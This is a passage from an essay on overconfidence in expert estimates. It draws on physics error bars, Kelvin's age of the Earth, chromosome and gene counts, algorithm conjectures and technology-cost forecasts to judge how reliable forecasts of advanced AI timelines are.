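| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | almost exact |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 1.0 too high |
| Official value, 1957 | 299,792.5 ± 0.4 | 0.1 too high |

Three of the first four measurements look acceptable on their own, but all four were too low. Raymond Birge, an American physicist who compiled recommended values of the constants, took the agreement between different methods as a sign that they were right. The usual formula for combining independent measurements gives these four an error bar of ±4.6, close to Birge's ±4. But averaging does not reduce an error that the measurements share, so Birge's value was further off, in sigmas, than any of the four. Under a normal distribution,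 the chance of a miss that large is about one in 25,000.

Birge had also shortened the error bar of the 1935 measurement, which consisted of almost 3,000 readings with a reported average deviation of 11 km/s. He separated the readings into a tight group of good ones and a scattered group of bad ones, and based the ±6 km/s on the good ones alone. The spread of all the readings was ±13.3 km/s. With that as the error bar, the modern value would have been less than one and a half sigmas away.

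People who used the speed of light in their work found some of the first signs that the official value was wrong. During the Second World War, engineers working on Oboe, a British radar system for guiding bombers, noticed that the official value gave wrong distances. A value of 299,787.6 km/s removed most of the discrepancy. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting an American radar system for surveying, got distances that disagreed with ground surveys. He checked the equipment and calculations for faults, and only as a last resort worked out what speed of light would make the distances agree. Meanwhile, Mary Jane Camplair analysed the same discrepancy for the US Army Map Service, and her correction implied almost exactly the same speed.

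### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating a measurement averages out random errors, because some readings are too high and others too low. A systematic error affects every reading in the same way, so taking more readings doesn't reduce it. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1912, he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Fifteen years later his result turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, as Henrion and Fischhoff recount.

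Physicists estimate the size of possible systematic errors from what they know about the apparatus, and they can't allow for a cause that has not occurred to them. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives several examples. For the first five years of experiments at the LEP particle collider, nobody suspected that nearby electric trains were affecting measurements of the mass of the Z boson. Current leaked from the railway lines, flowed through the vacuum pipe and changed the collider's magnetic field. At the US national standards laboratory, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled the measured half-lives of several radioactive substances.

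W. J. Youden, a statistician at the same laboratory, had already complained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (Youden, 1961) that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had estimated. Youden later collected 15 measurements of the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, made between 1895 and 1961. According to Cherry's *ERROR*, a University of Waterloo course handout, every value after the first lay outside the limits that the previous investigator had given.

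Youden thought error bars missed the true value because a laboratory changes almost nothing between its own readings, so they agree too closely. Another laboratory changes everything at once, and if it gets a different answer, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Physicists in Ottawa varied the ruler when they measured gravity by timing a ruler's fall in a vacuum. They dropped each of two carefully calibrated rulers 32 times and got averages of 980.6139 and 980.6124 cm/s². The gap is about eight times what the scatter of the readings would explain, and they would have missed it with only one ruler. Youden wanted experimenters to vary the ruler, the clock and the air pressure in planned combinations, so that the same 64 drops would show how much error came from each.

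Errors can also survive because investigators stop looking for them too soon. In 1957 Birge returned to the speed of light and noted that eight of the earlier results, by six investigators using four methods, had agreed with each other twice as well as their error bars implied they should. A new and precise experiment usually begins with faults that put its result far from the accepted value. Birge suggested that the investigator finds and removes these faults until the result comes close to the accepted value. "Then he stops!" Each correction may be justified, but any fault that happens to move the result towards the accepted value is likely to remain.

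Richard Feynman told a similar story in a 1974 speech about physicists who measured the electron's charge after Millikan. Each new value was supposedly a little higher than the last, because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their result was far above Millikan's. Feynman gave no figures, so the story is only weak evidence. Henrion and Fischhoff give a better-documented case, the measurement of how far certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well with one another. Later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found the reason in the experiments.

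Bailey found the same tendency in thousands of physics measurements, where two results for the same quantity agree better if they appeared at about the same time. He found no such pattern in medicine.

### Heavy tails

Shlyakhter's data suggest that lengthening every error bar by half would not have fixed physicists' overconfidence, because very large errors were too common. He compared old and new values for 79 particle masses and lifetimes, 185 magnetic properties of atomic nuclei and 76 measurements of how neutrons scatter. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were more than two sigmas off, compared with 5% on a normal curve. About 5% were more than four sigmas off, some 700 times the normal rate. The true record was probably worse, because Shlyakhter left out misses of more than ten sigmas as likely blunders.

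The excess therefore grows with distance from the centre, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. Shlyakhter showed that it can arise when stated sigmas are wrong by varying amounts. Suppose nine measurements in ten have a correct sigma, but the true sigma of the tenth is four times the stated one. Then about 10% of all measurements will miss by more than two stated sigmas, and about 2% by more than five. Nearly all of the very large misses come from the few bad error bars, and nobody can tell in advance which those are.

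David Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto, had far more data: about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. They came from particle physics, nuclear physics, medical trials and exercises in which many laboratories measure the same thing. Every quantity had at least five measurements. Instead of choosing one value as the truth, Bailey compared every measurement with every other measurement of the same quantity:

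z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ their stated sigmas. If the error bars are right and the errors are independent and normal, z should exceed 2 about 5% of the time. These are the shares of disagreements that Bailey found:

| Field | Beyond 2 sigmas | Beyond 3 sigmas | Beyond 5 sigmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medical trials | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
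| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

In medicine, disagreements of more than five sigmas were thus about 35,000 times as common as expected under a normal curve, and in the comparisons between laboratories they were about 200,000 times as common. Longer error bars alone would not fix this. In particle physics, making every error bar about 1.9 times as long would bring the disagreements beyond two sigmas down to the expected 5%, but about 0.4% of the pairs would still disagree by more than five of the longer sigmas, thousands of times the rate expected under a normal curve.

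The error bars were much better near the centre of the distribution. In nuclear physics, 38% of the comparisons differed by more than one sigma, when 32% should have. Bailey concludes that researchers judge the usual size of their errors fairly well but do badly on rare, large errors.

The best-fitting curves are Student's t distributions, which have a parameter ν that sets the weight of the tails. When ν is very large, the curve is almost normal. At ν = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no standard deviation. Bailey's four main sets had values of ν between 1.6 and 3.3. With ν = 2, errors of more than twenty sigmas are about a quarter as likely as errors of more than ten. On a normal curve, errors of more than six sigmas are over a million times rarer than errors of more than three.

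Bailey thinks the tails have this shape because of how researchers check their work. They repeat a measurement at other times, with other settings or instruments, and investigate if the results disagree. These checks are more likely to reveal a large error than a small one, but they can miss even a large error if they all share the same fault. In Bailey's model, ν depends on the number of independent checks and on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The low values of ν imply that most measurements pass only a few independent checks, however many the researchers think they have made.

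### Better measurements, and some remedies

Journals' preference for striking results can't explain the largest disagreements, although it might make published values disagree more than measurements in general. With normal errors, someone would have to suppress millions of studies for each false five-sigma result that appeared. The comparisons between laboratories are even stronger evidence, because the participants did not know the expected answer or each other's results. Neither journals nor an accepted value could have influenced them, and they disagreed most of all. One laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 ± 0.82 for a water sample whose true value was about 31.

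When Bailey looked only at national standards laboratories, which are among the best, 6.2% of the comparisons were still beyond five sigmas. Six of the most experienced did much better on physical standards such as length and mass, with ν at about 10. Even at that level, misses beyond five sigmas are about a thousand times as common as on a normal curve. The same six did no better than usual on chemical measurements, such as the amount of mercury in salmon. Their skill in stating uncertainty apparently did not carry over from one kind of problem to another, which is some reason to doubt that it would carry over from AI research to forecasting.

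Physicists' error bars have not clearly become more reliable over time. Excluding data from before 2000 did not make the tails lighter in most of the fields Bailey studied. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, tracked successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives. The measurements approached the modern value, but their errors did not shrink relative to the stated sigmas, because the error bars shrank too. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, describes the same pattern in the recommended values of Planck's constant, which converge but occasionally jump by more than their error bars.

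The Particle Data Group (2016), which publishes the standard tables of particle properties, has a partial remedy. When it averages several measurements, it calculates a scale factor:

S = √(χ² / (N − 1))

N is the number of measurements. To get χ², one divides each measurement's distance from the average by its sigma, squares the results and adds them up. If the measurements disagree more than they should, S is greater than 1, and the group normally multiplies the error bar of the average by S. This helps when the measurements have different faults. But for the four speed-of-light measurements from 1935 to 1941, S is only about 0.2, so the rule would not have widened the error bar, even though the average was more than four sigmas off. Independent measurements with those error bars would agree so closely only about once in eighty tries, so the close agreement should have made people suspicious.

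Blind analysis addresses the problem that Birge described. Somebody adds a secret number to the data, and the researchers learn the real result only after making all their corrections, so they can't stop correcting when it looks right. Isaac describes an elaborate version at Fermilab, where physicists measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider shifted the rate of the clock that timed the data, and six teams analysed the data, each with a further secret shift. In 2021 their result differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 sigma. The measurement has held up since, but theorists revised their prediction in 2025 and the discrepancy disappeared.

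There is a good argument against physicists simply stating longer error bars. Grégis points out that they use uncertainty both to decide whether results conflict and to combine them. Suppose two laboratories disagree by three sigmas and somebody looks for the reason. If both had doubled their error bars to be safe, the gap would be only one and a half sigmas and nobody would look. And if one laboratory doubles its error bar while the others don't, its result counts only a quarter as much when the results are combined.

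In 1951 two reviewers increased the error bar on Bergstrand's latest measurement of the speed of light from ±0.25 to ±2 km/s to cover errors that nobody had calculated. The original error bar turned out to be about right. Under international guidelines, laboratories should now justify each part of the stated uncertainty rather than add a large arbitrary allowance for the unknown.

This argument is convincing for people who make measurements, because short error bars help them find their mistakes. Someone who has to act on a published value before the next measurement doesn't get that benefit, and has good reason to assume a wider range than the one stated.

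### Ranges in the laboratory

Psychologists find overprecision even when no apparatus is involved. In experiments published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students to estimate quantities such as annual US egg production. For each, the students gave a range they thought had a 98% chance of containing the answer. Of 1,000 ranges, 426 missed, when about 20 should have. Other students received feedback on a first round of questions and did better on a second, but their ranges still missed about a fifth of the time.

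People seem to find ranges particularly difficult. Klayman, Soll and colleagues reported in 1999 that people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time, but that people showed little overconfidence when they chose between two answers and said how sure they were. A range of dates for the arrival of advanced AI is the kind of estimate people are worst at, while "will this happen before 2030?" is closer to the kind they handle well.

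People may not notice that the right answer keeps falling outside their ranges. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) ran three studies in which people stated their confidence, learned the right answer and reported how surprised they were. When people rated their confidence directly, those who had been surest were the most surprised to be wrong. When the studies measured confidence by the width of a range, this relationship did not hold, perhaps because people who gave narrow ranges did not think of them as strong claims.

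Physicists' surprise rates of 7% or 14% are much lower than the students' 43%, as one would expect if training, data and formal methods reduce overconfidence without eliminating it. The comparison is rough, because the students were guessing about subjects they had not studied, while physicists partly calculate their error bars.

### From measurements to forecasts

Shlyakhter also applied the test to forecasts. In 1972 the United Nations had projected each country's 1985 population, with low, medium and high variants. In 1983, 1985 and 1987, the US government's *Annual Energy Outlook* had forecast 1990 production and consumption for about 180 parts of the energy sector. Shlyakhter treated the span from the low to the high figure as a 68% range, or one sigma on each side, and measured how far off the forecasts were.

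To describe the results he used a number u, which measures how unreliable the stated sigmas are. When u is at least 1, the chance of missing by more than x sigmas, for x of 3 or more, is roughly

e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

A u of about 1 fitted the physical measurements, and a u of about 3 fitted the population and energy forecasts. That puts the chance of missing by more than three sigmas at about 10% for the measurements and 33% for the forecasts, compared with 0.3% on a normal curve. The 1987 energy forecasts were somewhat closer than the 1983 ones, but their ranges were also narrower, so they missed by about as many sigmas.

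The forecasters did not say that their ranges had a 68% chance of being right, so the exact figures depend on Shlyakhter's assumption. If they meant the ranges to be more certain than that, as words like "low" and "high" suggest, they did even worse. He also left out forecasts that missed by more than a hundred sigmas, which were those for 31 of the 164 countries and about a quarter of the energy forecasts. Such a miss usually means that the low and high figures were almost the same. The forecasters had varied a few assumptions in a model and got nearly identical answers, which shows only that those assumptions had little effect on the result. Someone who runs an AI forecasting model with several growth rates can make the same mistake.

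These results make it likely that experts' ranges for AI dates are too narrow, and that the true date will fall far outside them more often than a bell curve implies. A forecaster's central estimate may also improve for years while the ranges stay just as overconfident. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they all rely on the same trend, as Birge found when four methods gave the same wrong speed of light. Physicists' errors went in both directions, so their record doesn't show whether AI will come earlier or later than experts expect.

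Physicists' miss rates can't be applied to AI forecasts. The speed of light doesn't change, so physicists can measure it again with better instruments, but advanced AI will arrive only once, and nobody can check the date beforehand. Physicists also base much of their error bars on the scatter in their readings, while forecasters' ranges for AGI rest mostly on judgement. Both differences suggest that AI forecasts will be less reliable than measurements, though the physics data can't show by how much.

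Forecasters can borrow one of the physicists' remedies by settling a model's assumptions and corrections before anyone sees the date it produces. Those who instead check a model only when the date is surprising, and stop once it looks plausible, are doing what Birge described.

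## Scientific estimates that a whole field got far wrong

Birge's recommended speed of light was four error bars too low, but it was still within 0.006% of the true value. Scientists have sometimes settled on estimates that were wrong by much more, in one case by a factor of over a hundred. These larger errors usually came from an assumption that nearly everyone shared, so more careful work of the same kind didn't reveal them.

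### Kelvin's age of the Earth

William Thomson, the British physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, calculated the Earth's age from the heat escaping through its surface. Rock gets hotter with depth, by roughly 1°F for every 50 feet. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, which he read to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1862, Thomson assumed that the planet began as uniformly hot rock and had been cooling from the outside ever since. Soon after the start, only a thin skin would be cool, and the temperature would rise steeply below the surface. As the skin thickened, the rise would become gentler. Its steepness therefore gives the age:

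t = V² / (πκG²)

Here t is the age in years, V is how much hotter the molten rock was than the surface is now, G is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Thomson took 7,000°F for V, 1/50 of a degree for G and 400 square feet per year for κ, and got about 98 million years.

Lord Kelvin knew that his inputs were uncertain and allowed "very wide limits", putting the Earth's age between 20 million and 400 million years "with much probability". The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so even his upper limit was only about one-eleventh of the true age.

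Kelvin's 1897 paper *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life* put the Earth's age between 20 million and 40 million years, and probably much nearer 20 million. New laboratory work had shown that a typical volcanic rock is completely liquid at about 1,200°C, whereas he had earlier assumed 3,871°C. Because the calculated age depends on the square of the temperature, this correction alone reduced an estimate of 100 million years to just under 10 million. Allowing for the effect of pressure on melting raised it to about 24 million. The top of Kelvin's range was now only twice the bottom, down from 20 times in 1862, but the Earth's true age is more than 110 times the top of the new range.

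The experiments were sound, but they did not test Kelvin's assumption that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction, as it does through a solid block. Better measurements could not have corrected his estimate. Even with the best modern inputs, his calculation gives only 24 to 96 million years, as the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter point out in *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007).

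John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, attacked the assumption in the journal Nature in 1895. In Kelvin's model, a 4.5-billion-year-old Earth would have a cool skin so thick that the temperature would rise with depth only about a seventh as fast as it actually does. Perry realised that if the deep interior could flow, even very slowly, it would keep carrying heat to the base of the skin and stop it thickening. With a solid skin 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed interior, the observed temperatures fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years, more than twenty times Kelvin's limit.

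Perry had also supposed that rock conducts heat better when it is hot, and one of his examples made the Earth 1,300 times as old as Kelvin's estimate. Kelvin's reply, which appears in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, concentrated on this supposition. He cited measurements of five kinds of rock, which conducted heat about equally well or worse as they warmed. These measurements did not address Perry's argument about flow. Perry's follow-up letter, *On the Age of the Earth*, offered a more general solution for a cooling sphere.

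Kelvin thought he had already ruled out a fluid interior, because tides showed that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle were as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could be rigid over short periods and still flow over a billion years. He compared rock to shoemaker's wax, which Kelvin himself used in a demonstration. Over a year, bullets on top of the wax sank through it and corks underneath rose to the surface.

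Kelvin also trusted his figure because it agreed with estimates of the Sun's age. He ended his reply by quoting the American geologist Clarence King, who had estimated the Earth's age at 24 million years and noted that others had put the Sun's at 15 or 20 million. King said the agreement "certainly strengthens the physical case". But the agreement was a coincidence. The estimates for the Sun were too low because nobody knew about nuclear fusion, and those for the Earth because Kelvin had left out the flow of rock.

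England and his colleagues show that adding the heat from radioactivity inside the Earth to Kelvin's calculation barely changes the result, so his not knowing about radioactivity doesn't explain his error, although it is often given as the reason. Radioactive rock is spread through the whole 2,900-kilometre-thick mantle, but in 100 million years conduction can draw heat only from the outermost 100 kilometres. Scientists did later use the steady rate of radioactive decay to date rocks and find the right age. This showed that Kelvin was wrong, but Perry had already found the reason for Kelvin's error.

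*John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007), the research paper on which the American Scientist article is based, notes that geologists opposed Kelvin almost unanimously. In the 1860s many of them put no limit on the Earth's age. By the end of the century they had accepted that it was finite, a real gain from the dispute, but their own figures, like the physicists', were far too low. A geological estimate that Kelvin quoted with approval gave less than 17 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, which actually began about 540 million years ago. Archibald Geikie (1902), a leading geologist, thought the geological evidence implied probably not much less than 100 million years since the earliest life, but the true figure is at least 3.5 billion.

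### Forty-eight chromosomes

From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells had 48 chromosomes. The American zoologist Theophilus Painter had counted between 45 and 48 in 1921, with 46 in his clearest cells, but in 1923 he settled on 48. Textbooks gave this number without an error bar, although 48 ± 2 would have included the correct number, 46.

Chromosomes in older preparations lay so close together that they were hard to count. Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, used a drug to collect dividing cells at the stage when their chromosomes are compact. They then briefly soaked the cells in a weak salt solution, which spread the chromosomes out, and gently squashed the cells on a slide. They found 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 cells from four embryos. The other four cells were doubtful cases in which they counted 47 or 48.

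Other researchers had already seen 46 chromosomes without believing it. Tjio and Levan report that another team in Sweden had repeatedly counted 46 in liver cells and had suspended the study because it couldn't find the other two. Tjio and Levan also thought that many published photographs of human chromosomes fitted 46 better than 48, including one by T. C. Hsu, who had reported 48 in 1952 after greatly improving the technique. Levan had recently found 48 chromosomes in a cell from a long-running culture and had "naturally" taken this for the normal number.

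Researchers expected to find the 48 chromosomes given in textbooks, so they took a count of 48 as confirmation and a count of 46 as a mistake. Decades of counting therefore added little evidence. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), Tjio made many attempts, and had begun to suspect 46, before he obtained particularly clear slides. Even then, he and Levan declined to announce a new number for the whole species until somebody had checked the cells that produce sperm. Two British researchers did so later that year and confirmed the result.

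### A sweepstake on the number of genes

Before scientists sequenced the human genome, textbooks often said that people had about 100,000 genes. One rough calculation divided the genome's 3 billion letters by 30,000, a guess at the length of a typical gene. In 2000 Ewan Birney, who worked on the computer analysis of the genome, opened a sweepstake called GeneSweep at a meeting of genome researchers. Entrants bet on the number of human genes that carry the instructions for a protein.

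Early bets on the number of human genes averaged about 60,000. Even the lowest bet, just under 26,000 from Lee Rowen in Seattle, was too high, but it won in 2003, when the count stood at less than 25,000. Later work has lowered the count to about 20,000, so the average early bet was about three times too high.

Some of the high estimates of the number of human genes came from collecting short pieces of the messages that active genes produce and trying to group the pieces by gene. When two pieces of the same message didn't overlap, they could look like they came from two genes. Many people also expected humans to need far more genes than a worm, which has about 20,000.

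Geneticists at least disagreed openly about the number of human genes. In June 2000 a single issue of Nature Genetics carried estimates of roughly 30,000, 35,000 and 120,000. A cautious reader who treated that whole span as the plausible range would still have missed the true number, though by less than most of the bettors did.

### Conjectures about the speed of algorithms

In late 2026 AI systems overturned several long-held beliefs in theoretical computer science. One concerned matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers into a third. The school method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims,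 and Not 2*, reports that many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 2 October that this exponent is achievable, and another on 24 November that no method can beat it. Several mathematicians re-proved the October result in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it. When n, the number of rows, is a million, n^2.25 is about 32 times n².

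The evidence that the exponent for matrix multiplication is 2 had been one-sided. Researchers who find a faster method learn that the exponent is lower than previously known, but those who fail to find one learn very little. Showing that the exponent is above 2 would have required a proof covering every possible method. The best proofs of that kind showed only that multiplication takes at least a few times n² steps, which doesn't rule out an exponent of 2. The estimate was therefore partly a guess that improvements would continue all the way to 2, the lowest possible value.

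*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other beliefs in October, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and two widely used hypotheses said that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP.

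These margins are tiny. Even if each step of the new 3SUM algorithm took no longer than a step of the old one, the new algorithm would be twice as fast only when n had more than 370 digits. In practice, its steps also have an enormous fixed overhead. The estimated exponent of 2 was therefore within 0.04% of what anyone can now achieve, though nobody has shown that 1.9992 is the limit. Alman and Vassilevska Williams already have slightly better exponents, which they left out because the algorithms were much more complicated.

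But the hypotheses ruled out any improvement in the exponent, and other researchers had built on them. If a fast solution to some problem would also give a fast solution to 3SUM, researchers took this as a reason to think the problem was hard. That reason is now gone, so it is again an open question, for example, whether there is a substantially faster way to find three points on a line among n points in a plane. Some results had also depended on the exponent for matrix multiplication being 2, as expected. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention an equivalence between two hypotheses that holds only if the exponent is 2, and seven weeks later the exponent was shown not to be 2.

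Researchers were confident in the hypotheses because decades of attempts to find faster algorithms had failed. They had also shown that many other problems were equivalent to APSP, meaning that a substantially faster algorithm for one would give a faster algorithm for all. Failures on a dozen such problems therefore all reflected the same obstacle, even though they looked like separate confirmations. There was also a hint that 3SUM was easier than it looked, because someone who already has a suitable proof of the answer can check it in about n^1.5 steps. No comparable shortcut is known for testing whether a logical formula can be true, and a third major hypothesis, which concerns that problem, still stands.

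It would be unfair to treat the two hypotheses as forecasts that everyone firmly believed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that the hypotheses "were made to be tested", and a researcher can work out an assumption's consequences without being sure of it. But they also say that many people came to regard a closely related problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Both had tried to speed up such problems with a similar approach and failed. The algorithm that worked builds on methods published in 1981 and 1982.

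### What the cases have in common

| Quantity | Estimate | Stated range | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the Earth | 24 million years | 20 to 40 million | about 4.5 billion |
| Human chromosomes | 48 | none | 46 |
| Human genes | about 60,000 (average early bet) | none | about 20,000 |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 2 | none | 2.25 |
| Exponent of 3SUM | 2 | none | at most 1.9992 |
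| Exponent of APSP | 3 | none | at most 2.9995 |

Only Kelvin gave a range. He varied the melting temperature and the properties of rock but kept the same model of the Earth's interior, so his range covered only the uncertainty that would remain if that model was right. When the inputs improved, the range shrank, although he knew no more about the interior than before. The other estimates usually appeared as bare numbers, and people treated them as more certain than the evidence allowed.

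The checks were also weaker than they looked. People who counted chromosomes knew the expected answer, and algorithm designers kept running into the same obstacle in different problems. Kelvin's comparison with the Sun used a separate calculation, but two calculations can agree by accident, especially when each has a wide margin of error. The gene count fits this pattern less well, because the methods disagreed and most people believed the wrong ones.

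In three of the cases, good evidence for a more accurate answer was in print before the field accepted it. Perry's letters were in a leading journal, photographs showing 46 chromosomes were in books, and the lower gene estimates were available to most of the people who bet. The strength of this evidence is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Perry had mixed his best argument with a claim about hot rock that Kelvin could refute, and many biologists who welcomed Perry's conclusion admitted that they couldn't follow his reasoning.

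Like the errors in the physicists' measurements, these errors had no common direction, but they do suggest a way to examine a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Perry accepted Kelvin's arithmetic and asked which assumption would change the answer most if it were false. For many AI forecasts, one such assumption is how much AI will speed up AI research, and changing it can move the date by decades.

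### The estimates that held

A list like this proves much less than it seems to, because it includes only estimates that failed. Scientific consensus is often wrong if these cases came from 50 comparable estimates, but very reliable if they came from 5,000. Nobody knows the number, and it isn't clear which estimates would count as comparable. Henrion and Fischhoff's study of physical constants avoided this problem by also counting the accurate estimates, which made up 93% of its largest set.

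The features the failures share may also be common among successes. For example, American Scientist describes how geophysicists apply Kelvin's cooling model to the ocean floor, which forms hot at undersea ridges and cools as it moves away. The real floor has several layers with water circulating through them, but the model treats it as a uniform slab and still explains the depth of most of the seabed. It fails for very young floor and for floor older than about 80 or 90 million years.

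Suppose that 80% of badly wrong estimates and 70% of good ones depend on a single shared model. Someone who gives an estimate a 10% chance of being badly wrong should then raise that chance to only about 11% on learning that it depends on a single model. The true percentages are unknown. Dependence on one model is a good reason to look for evidence against that model, but by itself it does little to justify rejecting the estimate.

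These cases show that an estimate can be far wrong even when many capable people have accepted it for a long time. Biologists believed for more than thirty years that human cells have 48 chromosomes, although they could look at the cells. The cases also show how large an error can be when the model is wrong. Even if Kelvin's 1897 range for the Earth's age had been ten times as wide, it would not have come anywhere near 4.5 billion years. A reader who suspects that a forecast's model is wrong should look for a forecast based on a different model, because a wider range around the same date may not help.

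## How well experts have judged when a technology would arrive and how hard it would be

Unlike Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, a forecast about a technology can affect what it predicts, by changing how hard people work on it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing particles at them. Nearly all the particles missed, so the method used far more energy than it released, and Rutherford was right that it would never be a source of power.

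Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about Rutherford's speech and found its certainty irritating. Soon afterwards he thought of the chain reaction. If an atom that absorbs one neutron breaks up and releases two, those two can break up two more atoms, and the process continues without more neutrons from outside. Szilard didn't know which element would do this, but in 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium. In December 1942, nine years after the speech, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor.

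Wilbur Wright was just as wrong about flight. According to his 1908 remarks to the Aéro-Club de France, he told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew in 1903.

Forecasts of power from nuclear fusion, the joining of light atoms that heats the Sun, have instead been too optimistic. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid. When seven partners agreed in 2006 to build the experimental reactor ITER, they expected to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 the project's managers put the start of research at 2034.

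### The argument over the famous cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a major technology often still looks decades away a few years before it arrives, even to the people who build it. His examples were atomic power and flight. In his view, experts who say "fifty years" often mean only that they can't see how to do it, and they would feel the same if the breakthrough were two years away. He accepted that some of these forecasts turn out to be right, but argued that the forecaster can't tell which ones.

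Michael Aird examined the same cases in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), a reply to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, and found them less clear than they seem. Wright was recalling a private remark seven years after he made it. He may have embroidered it, or he may have made it out of frustration and not as a forecast. Ord himself notes that Rutherford might have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. Yudkowsky also cited the case of Fermi, who in 1939 called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When colleagues asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%, and Isidor Rabi replied that a 10% chance of dying is not remote.

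Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote" possibility, by which he meant a 10% chance. Yudkowsky reports this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which sounds much worse. One surprise doesn't refute a 10% forecast, just as Trump's win in 2016 didn't refute forecasts that he would probably lose. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky himself treated Fermi's doubt as a reasonable conclusion from the physics of the time. Fermi's wording still misled people, as "a serious possibility" did in the intelligence estimate on Yugoslavia, and anyone who heard only "remote" had little reason to prepare.

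Aird's main objection was that people looking for failures had picked these cases after the fact, the same selection problem as with Kelvin and the chromosomes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, answered in the comments on *Failures in technology forecasting* that hand-picked cases are still evidence if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 really important technologies, he argued, and two of them surprised nearly everyone, then the next one has at least a 2% chance of surprising them too.

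Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason not to rule out an early arrival, but it can't show how far off a typical forecast is. Measuring that requires collecting forecasts without knowing how they turned out, then counting how many were right and how many were wrong.

### Energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, by Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), is one of the few studies to test experts' stated ranges for technology. It is about costs instead of arrival dates, but the two are related, since a technology usually spreads once it becomes cheap enough. The study compared expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range, with forecasts from simple statistical models, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. It covered six technologies: nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar panels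 and two kinds of cell that make hydrogen from water (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*).

Some of the models used Wright's law, which takes its name from the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, not from the brothers:

cost = a · x^(−b)

Here x is the total amount produced so far, a sets the starting level and b sets how fast the cost falls. Every doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. If a doubling cuts it by 20%, ten doublings cut it by about 89%. Other models used Moore's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The models used no information about engineering or policy, but the width of their ranges could be based on how far costs had strayed from the trend in the past, whereas an expert has to judge how wide a range should be.

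The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges, which should contain the true cost 90% of the time, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, the models' medians were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead, so the experts were overconfident even over a fairly short period. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of costs in 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

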